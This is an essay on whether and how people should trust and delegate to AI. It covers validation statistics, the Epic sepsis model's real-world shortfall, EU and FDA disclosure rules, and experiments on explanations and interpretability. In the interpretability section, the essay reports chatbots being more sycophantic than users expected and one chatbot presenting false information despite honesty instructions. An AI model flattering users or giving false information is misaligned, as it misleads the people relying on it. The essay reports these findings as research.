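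In the first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income with help from either a human expert or an algorithm. The researchers randomly varied whether each option had an estimated return of 3% or 21%, and whether it invested the money automatically or left the final say to the participant. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, which was not significantly different from the neutral score of 4, so people showed no clear preference for a human as such. Across the three experiments, which also covered dating, both the expected benefit and the degree of control affected the choice, and their relative importance depended on the setting.

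AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023) reports a similar result from an earlier study by the same team. The more than 1,000 participants were much more likely to choose an algorithm when they heard that it had a higher chance of success than a human. Irlenbusch cites similar results from Chevrier and colleagues, who found that people delegated mainly based on the payoff they expected, and less on the number and size of an algorithm's errors.

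These choices between humans and algorithms were easier than most real ones. The participants in the investment experiment risked no money, and the gap between a 3% and a 21% return is obvious. They also had a figure for the human's performance, which people deciding whether to use an AI at work rarely have. Yin and colleagues suggest getting one by having people make some predictions themselves before they start using the system. The café owner could judge fifty old invoices whose errors have since come to light, without help, and then run the same fifty through the assistant.

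## How is an accuracy figure validated, and who can check it?

A figure such as "90% accurate" is a good reason to delegate only if a person also knows how many cases it comes from, how closely they resemble the cases at hand, what counted as a correct answer, and how well the alternative does. The café owner can find out most of this by testing her assistant on old invoices, but a hospital patient has to rely almost entirely on someone else's tests.

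### What "90% accurate" leaves out

Suppose the café owner runs fifty old invoices through the assistant and it gets 45 right. Its score is 90%, but fifty is a small sample, and luck could have pushed the score up or down. Statisticians handle this by asking which true accuracy rates would make such a score unsurprising. If the score is s on n test cases, a true rate p is compatible with it when

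|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The square root is the typical gap between the score and the true rate that luck alone produces. Multiplying it by 1.96 makes the range wide enough to include the true rate in about 95% of such tests. A score of 45 out of 50 is compatible with true rates from about 79% to 96%, while 4,500 out of 5,000 narrows the range to about 89% to 91%. Because of the square root, testing a hundred times as many cases makes the range about a tenth as wide.

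With the wider range, she still can't tell whether to delegate. In the earlier case, she is right about 84% of invoices, an error costs $1,000 and her time is worth $10 an invoice. Delegating would lose her $40 per invoice if the assistant's true accuracy is 79%, and gain her $130 if it is 96%. It helps that she judged the same fifty invoices herself, but only those where she and the assistant disagreed help show which of them is more accurate, and there may be only a handful.

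The formula also assumes that the test invoices are a fair sample of the ones she will get, printed and handwritten alike.

A single figure also hides what kinds of errors a system makes, which matters most when it looks for something rare. Suppose 1% of people have a certain disease. A test for it has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of those who are ill, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of those who are healthy. Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy people. The share of its alarms that are right is therefore

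90 / (90 + 990) = 8.3%.

So eleven in twelve positive results are false, although the test gives the right answer for 90% of people. Its negative results are far more reliable, since only 10 of 8,920 are wrong. A doctor might sensibly rely on it to rule out the disease but not to start treatment. Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare such tests, because a program that called everyone healthy would be 99% accurate but miss everyone who has the disease.

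Even a much better test can give mostly false alarms if the disease is rare enough. Timmerman Report's *The Other Side of Bayes* (2026) considers a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity for a disease that affects one person in a thousand. Among 10,000 people, it would give about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms would be right.

### Three kinds of test

Internal validation tests a system on cases from the same source as its training data, such as the 1,000 invoices that the assistant's developers held back. It catches a system that has only memorised its training cases, but it misses any fault that the training and test cases share. If the clerk who recorded the correct answers always overlooked a certain kind of double billing, the assistant would learn to overlook it too, and its misses would count as correct answers in the test.

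External validation uses cases from a different place, time or population. It can show that a system depends on one hospital's equipment or habits, though a good result at a second hospital doesn't guarantee one at a third. It often relies on old records, which staff may have corrected or completed after the system would have had to decide.

A validation described as "external" can still use data from the same hospital as the development data. *Predicting sepsis prognosis using deep learning with routine biomarkers* (2026) describes a model developed on MIMIC-III, a public database of patient records, and externally validated on 650 patients from a later database, MIMIC-IV. Both databases come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The "internal" validation used 73 patients from the researchers' own emergency department, so it was probably the better test of whether the model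 works elsewhere, though a very small one.

*Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026) reviewed 84 studies covering 235 models. Few of the models had undergone rigorous external validation, and most of the studies had a high risk of bias.

Prospective validation tests the system on new cases as they arrive, before anyone knows the outcome. Some data will be late or missing, as in normal use. Researchers can run the system silently, so that nobody sees its output, or study one that staff already use. When staff use the system, it can affect the outcome it predicts. An alarm may prompt treatment that prevents the illness, so that a correct warning looks false. It may also prompt tests and drugs that researchers later count as evidence of the illness, so that a false warning looks correct.

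None of the three shows that anyone is better off. To show that, researchers have to compare what happens to people with and without the system.

### A model that did worse than its developer stated

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

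Epic reported that the model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, explain this measure as the chance that a model gives a patient who has the condition a higher score than one who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5. An AUROC of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of alarms are right, and a hospital can't tell from it which score should trigger an alarm.

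*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alarm could have helped most. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 12% of alarms were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

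Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the gap on what Epic had counted as a correct prediction. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. An honestly calculated figure can therefore be of little use to a doctor who wants to identify patients she would otherwise miss.

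Later tests gave similar results to Michigan's. Patel and colleagues combined three studies of the model covering 11 sites and got an average AUROC of 0.65, with sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's models for hospital readmission and end-of-life care also fell short of the company's figures, with the end-of-life model scoring 0.76 against a stated 0.89. But developers' figures are not always inflated. Epic's model for patients whose condition is getting worse scored 0.79 against a stated 0.80.

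Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, at least roughly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it performed better than the old version in all four systems.

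Most of the model's alarms were still false. When the researchers set the alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alarms were correct, depending on the health system. The arithmetic is the same as for the rare disease. Of every 1,000 visits analysed at Michigan, about 41 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged about 163 of the other 959, so 25 of its 188 alarms, or 13%, were correct.

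Even that figure depends on what counts as one prediction. It treats a whole hospital visit as a single case. If each 15-minute score counts separately, and an alarm is right only if sepsis begins within four hours, one alarm in 69 at Michigan was right. The per-visit figure suits a hospital deciding which patients to watch closely during their stay, but a nurse deciding whether to respond immediately needs something closer to the four-hour figure.

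Because the model was already in use during this prospective test, its alarms might have prompted some of the orders for cultures and antibiotics that the researchers partly relied on to identify sepsis. They think the effect was small, because sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived and the hospitals had used the old one in the same way. They also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

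As of August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, and more than 100 still used the original.

### Strong results on simulated patients

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system for medical diagnosis. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts who choose what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then revise their ideas as results come in. On more than 300 very difficult cases, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

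Luck can't explain a gap that large. With about 300 cases, a score of 83% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 78% to 87%. The system also had to decide what information it needed, which is harder than answering an exam question that includes every relevant fact. Microsoft measured the AI and the doctors on the same kind of cases, so the study estimates both pAI and pH, the two accuracy rates in the delegation rule.

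The estimates apply to unusual conditions, though. The difficult cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks them because they are hard and instructive. Every patient in them has something serious to find, so the cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The patients were also simulated by a language model, which answered questions from the case record and made up plausible results for tests the record didn't include. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and sometimes refuse a test.

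The comparison with doctors is also narrow, because a general physician would normally refer these cases to a specialist. An AI that beats generalists might still do worse than the hospital as a whole. But many patients can't reach a specialist, and for them the generalist is the right comparison.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show what happens to patients, and reports plans for a hospital study. The results strongly support running that study, but they don't yet give a hospital the figure it would need before letting the system diagnose patients alone.

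### Why a chatbot's test scores say little about one person's task

Developers of general chatbots publish the chatbots' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. A user's task may resemble a benchmark's but require a different skill. For example, someone who asks a chatbot what could be causing a headache needs a list of possible conditions. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard found language models highly accurate at naming a patient's final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

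Benchmark questions also contain the facts needed for an answer, whereas a worried person may leave out a crucial symptom. Some questions may have appeared in the model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. Developers test a particular version with particular settings, while users may get a cheaper version or one the company has since changed.

Benchmarks are more useful for comparing models than for estimating accuracy on a particular task. If one chatbot beats another on almost every benchmark, it will probably read invoices better too. But its scores on medical or mathematical questions don't show how accurately it will read the café owner's invoices. She would learn more by testing it on fifty of them, even if the result only placed its accuracy between 79% and 96%.

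### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most explicit duties on accuracy. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess whether people can repay a loan, or are used in many medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life. The provider must state that level in the instructions for use and explain how it was measured. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could lower the accuracy. Where appropriate, they must cover performance for particular groups of people and give information about the training data.

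These rules would have forced Epic to explain its figure more fully, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy, because the appropriate level depends on the use. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or bank, not to the patient or loan applicant. An ordinary invoice assistant would almost certainly not count as high-risk.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

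In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI devices before companies can sell them. Most have come through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA lists the AI devices it has authorised and publishes summaries of the evidence, which vary in how much they reveal about the test patients. Authorisation is therefore some evidence that a device works, but not that it will work equally well in every hospital. The device rules don't cover some software that advises clinicians, provided that the clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves. Singh argued after the Michigan study that clinical software needs more oversight.

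For general chatbots, the nearest equivalent is the system card, a document that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish with a major new model. It describes the model's abilities, the risks the developer looked for and the test results. Outside testers contribute to some system cards, but the developer chooses most of the tests and decides what to publish. System cards can be hundreds of pages long, and few users could tell from one how far to trust the model with a particular job.

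### Labels for people who won't read the manual

A shorter document might reach more people. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues showed 16 people prototype AI labels modelled on the EU's energy labels for household appliances. Each label graded an image-recognition model on accuracy, energy use, speed and robustness. Most participants worked with AI, and none was a complete novice.

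The participants liked being able to compare models at a glance, and one said it was like shopping for a washing machine. But many misunderstood the labels. Robustness meant resistance to images that someone has altered to fool the model, but one participant thought it meant that the model rarely hallucinates, or makes things up. Others were unsure what the accuracy figure meant or didn't recognise the set of photographs it was based on. The participants were people in the field, so the general public would probably have more trouble.

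The labels also affected what people paid attention to. When participants described what they wanted from AI in general, they talked mostly about how good its results were. When they saw the labels, they mentioned energy use as often as accuracy. Whoever designs a label therefore has some influence over what buyers care about. A label that showed overall accuracy but not false alarms would have hidden the main problem with Epic's model.

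Participants disagreed about who should issue the labels. Many wanted a central, official or independent body but struggled to name one. Nearly half worried about subjectivity, for example that someone could bribe the authority or that developers could trick the system. One said this had happened with organic food labels. Another said he would rather test the models himself.

### Trusting the checker

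Few people can follow his example, because testing a system takes access to it, enough cases with known answers, and some grasp of statistics. A patient, unlike the café owner with his drawer full of old invoices, has no collection of past sepsis cases. Most people therefore have to trust someone else's test, as they do with medicines and aircraft. The tester doesn't need to understand how the AI works. The Michigan researchers showed that Epic's model did badly by comparing its scores with patients' records.

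On this view, a layperson who asks "how accurate is it?" would often do better to ask who measured the accuracy, whether they stood to gain from a good result, and which people it was tested on. These questions are easier to answer than technical ones, though not always easy.

The main objection is that a certificate can create trust the system doesn't deserve. Laux and colleagues, writing about the draft of the AI Act, argue that nobody can settle whether a complex system is trustworthy before it goes on the market. In their view, developers and users have to maintain trustworthiness through continuing controls, communication and accountability, while a certificate divides systems into acceptable and unacceptable. Under the draft, the developers of many high-risk systems could also choose to assess their own systems instead of using an outside auditor.

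Laux and colleagues also object that experts would decide which risks are acceptable on behalf of the citizens who bear them. Measuring how many false alarms a hospital gets for each case of sepsis takes expertise, but deciding how many to tolerate is partly a question of values. People from groups that have suffered discrimination may also have good reason to distrust an official seal that others accept.

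Epic's second model shows why a single certificate would not be enough, even from an honest and competent certifier. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many patients whom Michigan's setting would catch. A certificate would have to state the patient group, alarm setting and date of the test, and hospitals would still need to repeat the test on their own patients.

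Wong et al. and Patel et al. both recommend such local tests. A hospital can run one more easily than a patient can, because it has the records and usually the staff. But Wong et al. note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them, so a patient who assumes the hospital has checked may be wrong.

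## Does being able to inspect the algorithm change people's trust or their judgement?

Being able to inspect an AI often makes people trust it a little more, but it has seldom helped them notice when the AI is wrong. The findings on trust are inconsistent, partly because researchers have tested very different kinds of inspection. Yu and Li (2022) note that trust rose with openness in some earlier studies, didn't change in others, and rose and then fell in still others.

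The developer could let the café owner inspect her invoice assistant in three ways. It could give her the code and parameters. It could sell her a simpler model that she can follow from start to finish, such as a rule that flags any invoice charging for more crates than the delivery note lists. Or it could keep the complicated assistant and attach an explanation to each decision, such as a note that invoice 31 charges for twelve crates when only ten arrived.

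Any of these might raise her trust, help her catch errors, or both. If she trusts the assistant more but is no better at catching its errors, she will follow it more often whether it is right or wrong.

### Seeing the code and hearing the reasons

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, separately tested how access to an algorithm and an explanation of it affect trust. One scenario was a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, and the other was a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanation had a larger effect than access on how trustworthy people found the algorithm. Openness also had some effect on trust in the human official, but this effect differed between the scenarios.

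*A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the experiment in China. Explanation again raised trust, but this time access did too, and the effects were larger where officials had more discretion. It isn't clear why access would reassure people who can't read code, but they may be reassured that someone else could check it, or see openness as a sign that the government has nothing to hide.

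Both experiments measured trust, not whether people could tell a correct refusal from a mistaken one. Seeing the code would probably not help most people tell the difference. As the first section explained, the café owner could see every parameter of her assistant and still not know why it queried an invoice.

Explanations in plain language raise trust more consistently. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give recommendations to the public. In their first experiment, 717 people saw an explanation of the procedure, an explanation of the reasons, both, or neither. Any explanation made people trust the system more and follow its recommendation more often. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to the effort of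 explaining, whatever the explanation contains, in which case they are not using it to judge whether the recommendation is good.

In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) found something similar for delegation. They surveyed representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six systems each, in areas such as finance, health and employment. Adding a non-technical explanation modestly increased people's willingness to let the systems decide, mainly by improving their attitude to the systems and much less by changing what they believed about them.

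### Feeling that one understands

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, showed that people can feel they understand an algorithm merely because they believe an explanation is available, even if they never read it. According to Ostinelli and colleagues, knowing they could read the explanation gives people a feeling of power, which they mistake for understanding. They may then rely on the algorithm without good reason. The strength of the effect depended partly on whether people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively.

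Suppose the invoice assistant has a button labelled "How does this work?" that the café owner has never clicked. She knows no more about the assistant than she would without the button, but she may feel better informed and check fewer invoices. A developer could therefore gain trust by adding the button, regardless of what it shows.

This is an example of what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of people to think they understand how things work until they have to explain them. To measure it, researchers ask people to rate their understanding of something, explain it in detail, and then rate their understanding again. A larger drop in the rating indicates a greater illusion.

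A poster by Cadario (2020) reports that the illusion of understanding is greater for a human doctor than for a medical algorithm. Bonezzi (2022) extended the idea to other decisions. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) illustrates this work with the example of a judge or an algorithm deciding the punishment for stealing a car. Most of us couldn't say how the judge would weigh the facts, but we feel as if we could.

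People who refuse an AI because they can't see how it works may therefore be holding it to a standard that they wrongly think human experts meet. Their demand for an explanation can still be reasonable, because a defendant can at least ask a judge for reasons and appeal against them.

Closing the gap in felt understanding seems to attract users. Cadario also ran Google advertisements, shown 14,013 times, for an app that checks for skin cancer. People clicked more often on the version that briefly explained how the algorithm worked. But clicking on an advertisement doesn't show that someone would rely on the app's diagnosis, and nobody could have learned from a one-line explanation how often the app misses a melanoma.

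### A model simple enough to follow

A short formula that people can read and apply themselves should do better than a button. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 Americans, who estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighborhood with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see its formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

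The two-fact model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw this formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model and no formula, even though in the first experiment they rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. They would have done better to follow it more, because the model was more accurate than they were.

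The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula doesn't account for how unusual this is, so the two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the predicted price. People who could see the formula corrected the model's prediction less than people who couldn't, even though they had the information needed to spot the problem. A second experiment with prices closer to the American average gave the same result.

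Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the strange apartment, and their last two experiments support this. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, seeing the formula made participants worse at this again, unless a message warned them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

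The café owner could therefore avoid the harm by reading each invoice before looking at the assistant's reasons, or the assistant could flag invoices unlike those it learned from. But even with these precautions, participants who saw the formula were not detectably better at correcting the error. The experiments covered one task and one type of model, and the participants were not property experts, who might have used the formula better.

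### When openness puts people off

People who learn how an algorithm works sometimes use it less, even though its advice is good. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) found that 95% of 450 students wanted to know how an algorithm that advised them worked. But in an exercise on stocking spare parts, students who got an explanation followed the advice less often than those who didn't.

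The researchers then ran a larger experiment with 509 people, who forecast the demand for ten products from ten periods of past sales. After making their own forecasts, participants saw an algorithm's and could revise. Haubitz and colleagues measured how far they moved towards it:

weight on advice = (first forecast − final forecast) / (first forecast − advice).

Someone who first says 1,000, sees advice of 800 and settles on 900 has moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 50%. Everyone received the same advice. One group heard nothing about its source, another heard that it was the average of the past ten periods, and a third got an explanation of a neural network.

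| What participants learned about the algorithm | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Weight on advice | Average error of final forecast (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 | 49% | 111 |
| It takes a simple average | 6.36 | 36% | 135 |
| It is a neural network | 4.64 | 56% | 107 |

The people who understood the algorithm best used it least and made the worst forecasts. The algorithm's average error was 66 units, so all three groups would have made better forecasts by copying it. People who thought the algorithm was too simple for the job discounted its advice, while those who thought it was too complex did not.

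The participants' suspicion of the algorithm was mistaken, because demand had no trend and the average of past sales was the best possible forecast. If demand had been rising steadily, that average would have been too low and their suspicion would have been sensible. They knew what the algorithm did but not whether it suited the data, which they needed to know to judge how much to rely on it.

Other experiments also give little support to the idea that people trust or choose an algorithm more when they know more about it. Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner found in 2020 that giving people more information about an AI that helped them classify texts could lower their trust in it. In the hiring experiments by Dargnies and colleagues, giving workers and managers details of how the algorithm worked did not make either group more likely to choose it.

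### Explaining one answer at a time

Most modern AI is too complicated to reduce to a formula, so developers often explain individual answers instead. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations with the speed-dating task from earlier sections. Across two experiments, 1,511 people estimated the chance that a couple would want a second date, saw an AI's estimate, and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the facts that most influenced the AI's estimates in general, and others saw a chart of the facts that influenced its estimate for that couple. Separately, some participants learned the outcome after each couple.

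The charts raised the weight people put on the AI's advice by 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, but only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. Learning the outcomes raised it by about 0.3 standard deviations. Neither type of chart made people's predictions more accurate.

Nobody reported difficulty understanding the charts. The problem is probably that a chart showing that attractiveness counted most looks much the same whether the prediction is right or wrong. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from image recognition, in which a tool that highlights the parts of a photograph a model is using produced almost the same highlighting as evidence for a Siberian husky and for a flute.

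Explanations are more useful when people can check them against something else. If the assistant tells the café owner that it counted twelve crates on the invoice and ten on the delivery note, she can look at both documents, but she can't do much with being told that the supplier's name and the total mattered most. With chatbots, a link to a source lets people make this kind of check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased reliance without improving joint decisions, while access to sources may have helped people spot wrong answers. But citations can also raise trust when the source barely supports the answer, so they help only people who open them.

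Letting people correct the AI's reasoning may help too. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes tests of models that first identify features people can name, then base their answer on them. Such a model might record a bird's wing color and beak shape before naming the species. A user who sees that the beak shape is wrong can correct it and get a new answer.

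Experts who could see the features but not change them agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time, so they must have agreed with a wrong answer in at least 11% of cases. Experts who could make corrections agreed with the model's first answer 66% of the time and were more accurate overall. Making corrections led laypeople to agree with the model more often, but it improved accuracy only for those using an inaccurate version. The researchers worry that people without expertise follow the model when unsure.

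In the experiment reported in *Will Algorithms Blind People* (2020), even experienced people missed some of the mistakes, and being able to trace how a decision came about was not enough to prevent wrong decisions.

### A view inside a language model

Researchers can now read some of what happens inside a language model while it processes text. At each layer, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and some patterns in these numbers are associated with particular kinds of behavior. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a display for ordinary users based on these patterns.

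To find the pattern for empathy, they had a small language model answer questions under instructions to be compassionate, and again under instructions to be detached. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The result, b, is a direction that runs from detached to compassionate. When a user writes instructions for a new chatbot, the model's activations at the end of those instructions, a, give a score:

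s = (a · b) / |b|.

The score measures how far the activations lie in the compassionate direction. The researchers did the same for seven other pairs of traits, including honesty versus sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree).

They then asked 80 Americans to design a chatbot for emotional support, and showed 42 of them a chart of these scores before they chatted with it. People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more afterwards, averaging 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 for the others. They called the chart helpful and wanted to use it again. But they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior, didn't revise their instructions more often, and ended up with chatbots whose personalities were similar to everyone else's.

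The increase in trust is uncertain. The groups differed in trust after the chat, but the change from before to after did not differ significantly between them. It is clearer that participants could have learned something from the chart and mostly didn't use it. Compared with the scores, they had overestimated how honest their chatbots would be and underestimated how sycophantic. One participant did notice that the chart showed honesty as a low priority despite explicit instructions, and then saw the chatbot present false information.

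Users also couldn't tell which scores were reliable. In the researchers' own checks, the scores for traits such as empathy and formality closely followed the level set in the instructions. The score for making things up, which is probably the one a worried user would most want to know, followed it only weakly.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets people experiment with a model's internals. It shows which words each layer's activations are closest to, and lets users copy activations from one sentence into another. If a user copies the right ones from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into a sentence about the Colosseum, the model places the Colosseum in Paris, which shows that those activations carried information about the location. A test with 61 non-experts was inconclusive about whether people learned more from this tool than from an existing teaching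 tool.

In an earlier workshop with philosophy students, one participant gave a model a list of male and female job titles that ended with "pilot" and a blank. The word "steward" ranked high in the middle layers, but the model's final answer was a different word. Someone who saw only that answer would not have known about "steward". But the student couldn't tell whether the result reflected a general tendency in the model, which a person deciding whether to rely on the model would need to know.

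### Is testing enough?

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that nobody needs to see inside an AI to judge whether to trust it. On this view, trusting an AI means expecting it to meet some requirement, such as handling 95% of handwritten invoices correctly. The requirement concerns only what the AI does with the cases it gets, so someone who can run the AI on any cases they choose can test whether it meets the requirement. Shen points out that doctors already rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

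Shen also argues that inspection is not sufficient for complex systems. Programmers check a long program by running it as well as reading it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about bugs in some code with the words "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

The weak point is assuming that people can run enough tests. Suppose the assistant makes a disastrous error on one invoice in 10,000. The chance of seeing no such error in n tests is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% only when n reaches about 30,000. At forty invoices a month, the café owner would need more than sixty years to run that many tests. If the error came from a readable rule, such as approving every invoice from a certain supplier, she could find it in a minute. Shen accepts that testing can take enormous effort, and that inspection can help when data are scarce or the requirement is hard to specify.

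Rudin argues nearly the opposite, that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read. She is as critical of explanations as of black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so if the black box is still needed, the explanation must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads people in the other 10% of cases, and they can't tell which cases those are.

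An explanation can also match a model's answers but be wrong about how the model reached them. COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The formula could have predicted COMPAS's scores well without showing how COMPAS calculates them, though this doesn't settle whether the scores are fair.

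Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks make typing errors in 1% of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but some may not know that the score leaves it out. They could see such an omission in a three-rule model by reading the rules.

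Rudin's case is strongest for data that already come as meaningful facts, such as ages, past convictions or invoice totals. She argues that simple, readable models are usually about as accurate as complicated ones on such data. Her case is much weaker for free text and general-purpose agents, because no model simple enough to read can hold a conversation. The café owner could use AI to read the handwriting and a simple rule to compare the figures with the delivery note. She would then have to test only the AI's reading of the handwriting.

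### What experts can do with access

The apartment experiments show why access to a model's formula is valuable, although they are often cited against readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments their model would misprice because they had read its formula and seen how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. They say that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. The participants had the same formula, but they saw each apartment only briefly and had no reason to look for the model's weak points.

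An expert can use what they find inside a model to decide what to test. Shen gives the example of an image classifier that relied on spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Someone who discovers this can predict that the classifier will fail on spoons without sauce and on sauce without spoons, and then test both. Auditors can also look for inputs that the law forbids, such as race, or for proxies for them.

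Developers can use what they learn from inspecting a model to improve the system. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. The performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. The larger gains came from seeing what the models had learned, which exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how people had collected them.

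For much of their work, auditors need to be able to run the system on cases they choose, as often as they like. A member of the public who can use an AI only through a website with a daily limit can't do this, and someone whose loan application was rejected by an AI may not even know the AI exists.

Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which even people who build AI systems trusted the output of explanation tools too much and used it for purposes the tools didn't support. Another study they cite found that some tools for highlighting parts of an image give similar results whether or not the model has learned anything. An auditor therefore has to test the explanation too, for example by changing the input that supposedly mattered and seeing whether the answer changes.

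## Why do people distrust an AI trained on few cases, and are they right to?

People often treat training cases as an AI's experience, and they distrust an AI with few of them much as they might distrust a newly qualified doctor. They are right that a system trained on very few cases usually makes more errors. But after a certain point extra cases barely help, and the number of cases doesn't reliably predict how well the system will handle an unusual patient or invoice.

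The café owner could have three different worries about her invoice assistant. Its developers may have trained it on only 200 invoices. They may have used 10,000, but with almost no handwritten bills like the ones she gets from small suppliers. Or the clerk who recorded which invoices were correct may have made many mistakes. Hearing that the dataset was large would settle only the first worry.

### Training cases as experience

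For *EUCA* (2021), Jin, Fan and colleagues interviewed 32 adults around Vancouver who had no technical knowledge of AI. The participants imagined using an AI for tasks such as pricing their house or predicting their risk of diabetes. To decide whether to trust it, most wanted to know how accurate it was. Some also wanted to know how much data it had learned from, and one said the database "is actually the experience that AI has".

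Another participant concluded that the developers must have had enough data because the AI gave a narrow range for the risk of diabetes. That inference is reasonable if the range accurately reflects the AI's uncertainty, but a badly trained system can also give a narrow range and be wrong.

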